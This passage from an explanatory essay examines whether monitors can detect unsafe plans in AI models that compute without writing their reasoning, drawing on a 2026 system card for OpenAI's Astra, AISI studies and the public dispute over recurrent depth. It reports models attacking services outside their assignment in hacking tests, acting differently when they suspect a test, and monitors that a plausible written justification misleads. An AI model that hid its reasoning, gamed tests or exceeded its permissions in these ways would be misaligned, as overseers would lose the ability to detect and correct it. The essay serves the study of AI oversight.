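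Dangerous plans may also be rare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks in which a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses, or 0.063 per cent, for severe misbehaviour. If dangerous plans were equally rare, and a probe detected 95 per cent of them but raised a false alarm on 1 per cent of other cases, about 17 of every 18 alarms would be false. The probe could still select transcripts for closer review, but an alarm alone couldn't justify stopping an agent.

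These are limits of current tools, and better decoders could overcome them. OpenAI says it is investigating activation monitoring, among other alternatives. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, research on models' internals has so far produced few practical techniques for supervising them.

### Variables with no effect, or no effect yet

An undetectable variable is harmless if it never affects anything the network does, under any inputs, like the unit in the two-unit network that sends no signals back.

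A dangerous variable cannot be unobservable in this permanent sense, because it has to change some behaviour to do damage. A monitor may still miss it if its effect occurs outside the record, as when the truck's printout shows only the temperature while the destination bit steers the truck. A monitor may also miss it if the effect comes later, as with the optimised hidden vectors that left a language model's text unchanged at first and then made the model recommend a suspicious link.

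Waiting for the effect is acceptable if someone can reverse it. But if the first visible difference is that an agent has deleted the only copy of a database, the monitor detects the unsafe run too late to prevent the loss.

### Tests that bring the difference out early

Before the truck reaches the fork, an engineer can copy the network, show the copy a simulated fork and see which way it steers. Such tests weaken the argument's conclusion, because a difference in behaviour can appear in the laboratory before it appears in use.

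OpenAI ran such a test after the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very difficult hacking exercises and planted a second vulnerable service that they had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted service in 55.4 per cent of runs, while Astra did so in none. Easier tasks might not have revealed this tendency in Sol.

A result of no failures is harder to interpret. If 10,000 independent tests show no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.03 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, or about 300 failures in a million runs. This bound holds only if the tests resemble real use. OpenAI says that Astra's result of zero failures does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real settings.

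A network may also detect that it is being tested. Suppose an unsafe goal affects its actions only when it detects no test. In any test it detects, the network will then act as it would without the goal, so its actions will not reveal the goal.

To make its coding simulation realistic, OpenAI took recorded tasks from its employees, restarted them partway through and let the model write the next turn, while another model simulated the tool responses. A judge that compared each simulated continuation with the real one mistook the simulation for the original 42.6 per cent of the time. A perfect simulation would reach 50 per cent. Astra still wrote that it might be in a test in 9.6 per cent of these tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol.

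Astra received 53 per cent fewer severe flags than Sol overall, and about 57 per cent fewer when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model had written such a suspicion. Written suspicion therefore does not explain Astra's better result, but suspicion that neither model wrote down could still have affected it.

Other evaluators are more cautious. In Apollo Research's tests, Astra expressed awareness of a test in 41 to 51 per cent of samples at the two highest effort settings, and Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment. Test awareness could also make a model seem more dangerous than it is. In a simulated hacking exercise by AISI, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in some runs, and it often considered that the environment might be a simulation. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that the environment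 was simulated, the exercise overstates the danger.

### Self-correction helps auditors and undoes edits

When a network's inputs keep pulling its hidden state back to a particular value, deliberate changes to the state fade just as accidental ones do. In the one-number loop that halves every disturbance, an overseer who wants to hold the state 8 above its resting point must add 4 on every pass.

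| | State that the inputs keep correcting | State that the inputs no longer report |
|---|---|---|
| A fault | Fades | Stays |
| An overseer's edit | Fades unless repeated | Stays |
| Replay from a recent log | Works after a waiting period | Fails without the original input or a snapshot |
| An unrecorded choice | Cannot last | Can last |

A self-correcting state is easy to audit because an auditor can recompute it approximately from a recent log, even after an old fault. The network also can't easily store hidden information that neither its inputs nor its weights imply.

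The same property works against an overseer who wants to remove something. In the experiments on Huginn and Ouro, the models' answers survived the early deletion of a single concept. If the prompt and the weights together imply an unsafe plan, a network might likewise derive the plan again after someone deletes it. The overseer would find no trace of the plan right after the edit, so they have to check again several passes later. Changing the prompt or the weights is more durable, as is pushing the state all the way to another attractor if the network has several.

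If a variable in the hidden state is corrupted and nothing the network observes correlates with it, only the network's own dynamics can repair it. Suppose a recurrent agent is told to ask before deleting files and stores this instruction only in its hidden state, where a fault later reverses it. What the agent observes during ordinary work will not correct the error, because the files look the same whether or not it should ask. If the instruction is repeated at regular intervals, a network that has learned to use the reminders can repair its state.

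### The dispute over Astra

Computation that models do not write down became a public controversy in September 2026. On 1 September, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its forthcoming model, Astra. An anonymous source told the outlet that the technique improved performance but would reveal less of the model's thinking. The outlet added that this was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra.

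Many safety researchers were alarmed, because they rely on written reasoning to detect misbehaviour. A year earlier, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had called this kind of monitoring a new and fragile opportunity for safety. Its co-authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means the longest chain of layer computations before the model has to write a token. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence, but that a model of this depth should still have to write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki also said that monitoring was getting harder for reasons that did not depend on the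 architecture.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates the reply with invented figures. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, a model within a factor of two would apply at most 240 before each token. GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96, and that doubling caused no comparable alarm. By this reasoning, the number of layer computations matters for monitoring, not whether they come from new layers or repeated ones.

Some critics accepted this for Astra. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, called the clarification great news and described the change as a minor increase in unreadable computation. The remaining objections are mostly about what may happen next. Kahn found that several experts feared a precedent that other companies would copy and extend. *Astra is hard to monitor* collects further reactions. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, warned that OpenAI could now massively increase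 the recurrence. Alex Mallen, another researcher, warned that outsiders would find it harder to know whether the company was being safe.

The likelihood of such an increase depends partly on how much computing power it requires. According to Astral Codex Ten, each extra loop uses computing power that could instead go to more written reasoning, so the best number of loops may be small. Models also learn to reason in words from human text, and no comparable training material exists for long reasoning in vectors. A better training method could remove both obstacles.

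Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety employees who had called for industry-wide commitments to keep reasoning monitorable. Understanding AI reports that the three believe their dismissal was related to this work. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and that its decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

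### Looping within a token and memory across tokens

Looping within a token adds a limited amount of computation. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, explain why longer text doesn't remove this limit. In a transformer, a later token can read what earlier tokens computed, but only from lower layers. So if a model updates a running state at every token, and each update depends on the last, the state must move up at least one layer each time. Looping gives the state more layers to move through, but it still eventually reaches the last one.

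A model with 240 layer computations per token can therefore perform at most about 240 dependent steps before it has to put an intermediate result into words, which a monitor may be able to read.

A latent memory removes this limit if it carries information from the top layers back to the bottom layers at the next token. After 1,000 tokens, the same model could have carried out 240,000 steps in sequence without having to pass through text. The model could keep a plan in this memory and revise it throughout a long task.

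If a looped transformer's loop adds no randomness, the transcript determines everything the model keeps between tokens, so an unwritten choice cannot persist. In a model with a latent memory, however, an unrecorded random draw or a fault could enter the memory and affect behaviour much later.

The boundary is less sharp in practice, because the Gated DeltaNet layers in some current models already carry memory from token to token, though only within a single layer. Passing memory from deep layers back to shallow ones forces training to proceed one step, or one block of steps, at a time. Despite this constraint and safety researchers' concerns about recurrence across steps, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend more research on it, because they consider written reasoning an inefficient way to keep track of a changing situation.

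### How much reasoning goes unwritten

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a system card that reports a substantial decrease in the monitorability of the model's written reasoning. OpenAI compared monitors given only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. It scored each monitor by multiplying the share of positive cases it detected by the share of negative cases it cleared. If the record given to a monitor contains no information about which cases are positive, the two shares add up to 1, so the score cannot exceed one quarter.

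Monitors that read only the reasoning, or both the reasoning and the actions, did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Monitors that read only the actions did better. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning that often omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. *Monitoring Monitorability* had likewise found that longer written reasoning is typically easier to monitor.

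Astra is also better than Sol at following instructions about the form and content of its reasoning. At around 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded in 60.9 per cent of cases and Sol in 16.1 per cent. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. If this is right, a task too hard for the model to solve silently should still leave readable traces.

The causes are in dispute. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the architecture does not explain the increase in control. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that monitorability fell by more than general capability growth would predict, so something else must have changed, and names recurrent depth as one candidate. It points out that OpenAI had earlier found that control decreased with further training, whereas in Astra it increased. This is a reason to look for another cause, but it does not show that the loops are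 responsible. A direct test would be to train an otherwise identical model without the loops.

According to the Russian business magazine Инк, a later OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra linked the loss of transparency to architecture, training methods and efforts to reduce computation, as well as to growing capability. That does not contradict the system card, which rules out architecture only as an explanation for models' increased control over what they write. Loops could let a model do more without writing but have little effect on that control.

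AISI's findings of December 2026 go beyond OpenAI's models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. For example, Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

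Giving a monitor more text can make it miss more violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an AISI test in which one version of Astra looked for violations in the records of another. It missed 19 per cent of them when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. An ideal Bayesian observer would do no worse on average with extra evidence, because it could ignore that evidence, but a real monitor can accept a plausible justification for an action it would otherwise flag. However, *Monitoring Monitorability* found that written reasoning generally helps.

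### What is proved and what is conjecture

The three premises provably imply the conclusion, because no monitor can separate cases that produce the same record with the same probability. An observer also provably cannot correct its estimate of a variable that the measurements never reveal, unless the variable's own dynamics remove the error. Both results hold for networks of any size, but they do not establish that any particular frontier model meets the premises.

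Experiments on smaller models show that networks can keep a wrong value indefinitely, rebuild deleted content, and produce identical text from different hidden prompts. Most of this evidence comes from small networks or language models with a few billion parameters, and the content was a maze solution or the name of a country rather than an unsafe goal.

Developers and AISI have measured related abilities in frontier models. The models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, shape their reasoning on request and sometimes say they suspect a test. In many of these tests, researchers told the models to hide something, so those results show what the models can do but not how often they do it unprompted.

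It is still conjecture that a frontier model carries a lasting unsafe goal or plan that does not appear in its written record, that Astra's loops caused the fall in monitorability, and that companies will extend the loops until models no longer need to write. The hope that activation monitoring can replace written reasoning is also untested at this scale.
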